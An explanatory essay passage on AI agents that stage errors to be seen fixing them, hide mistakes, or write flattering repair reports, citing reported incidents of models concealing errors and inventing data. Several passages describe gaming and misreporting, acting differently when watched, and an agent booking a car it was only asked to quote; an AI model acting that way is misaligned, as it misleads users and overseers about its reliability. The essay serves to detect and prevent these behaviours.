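A model could also pick up the habit in training without anyone intending it and without planning to deceive anyone. Suppose people compare two runs with the same result, one without errors and one with an error and a cheerful fix, and tend to prefer the second. Training the model on those preferences would make cheerfully fixed errors more common, most likely the ones that are easy to fix.

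An agent could look better at catching its mistakes by staging errors and then fixing them. Suppose an agent makes 10 real errors in 100 tasks and catches 5 of them, so its catch rate is 50% and its reliability is 95%. If it also stages an error in 15 of the other tasks and fixes every one, it catches 20 of 25 errors. Even a user who checks every result would put its catch rate at 80%, although its reliability is still 95%.

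Current evidence suggests that models are more likely to hide errors than to stage them. In most experiments on robots and chatbots, people trusted a machine less after seeing it fail, so training a model on human approval may reward it for hiding its mistakes. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* announced six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) describes one case in which GPT-5.6 Sol wrote instructions during training to hide mistakes and invent missing data. In another case, an internal model made up earnings figures that it could not find.

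Bad incentives could plausibly lead agents to stage recoveries, but none of the incidents Constantin describes is a staged recovery. In the closest case, unreleased models uploaded data to temporary file-hosting sites so that they could cite it. A reader might mistake such a citation for independent evidence, but the models created a source to cite, not an error to repair.

Developers say they want to avoid such incentives. The current Spec warns that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails to use its abilities where people most need them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company aims to benefit users, not to maximise revenue or time on site that does them no good. OpenAI can also adjust how its models present themselves. An October update listed in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering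 for free users and those on the cheaper Go plan. These statements of intent and changes of tone do not rule out staging.

An agent might make mistakes in order to be seen fixing them. Developers could test for this by running the agent on the same tasks with and without a user watching. If it makes easily fixed errors more often when watched, that is a warning sign. Developers could also remove much of the incentive by having graders score the result and the accuracy of the agent's report, without seeing how impressive the repair looked.

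### Rewriting a report

Even when an error is real, an agent can describe its repair in a way that mainly makes the agent look good. Here is an invented report on the O'Hare booking:

> Good news! I noticed a problem with your rental, acted quickly and put everything right. Your quotes are ready, and you don't need to do anything.

A more useful version, with invented details, would be:

> You asked for quotes, but I booked a car. I treated your request as an instruction to book, and I don't know why. I cancelled the booking four minutes later, and the rental site now lists it as cancelled (reference 48213). I have not checked whether the company charged your card or will charge a cancellation fee. Could you check your card statement? The three quotes are below, but I have not checked whether they include taxes. My settings haven't changed, so I could make this mistake again.

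The first version leaves out that the agent caused the "problem with your rental", much as some apologies attribute a mistake to an outside cause. Its most harmful claim is that the user needn't do anything, when nobody has checked for a fee. In the second version, the agent asks the user to look in a particular place, which is more helpful than a general warning to verify the output.

The second version also avoids a confident claim about the cause, since an agent's explanation of its own behaviour may be wrong. If the developer later finds the cause, the vendor can tell the user. The report also makes no promises that the agent can't keep.
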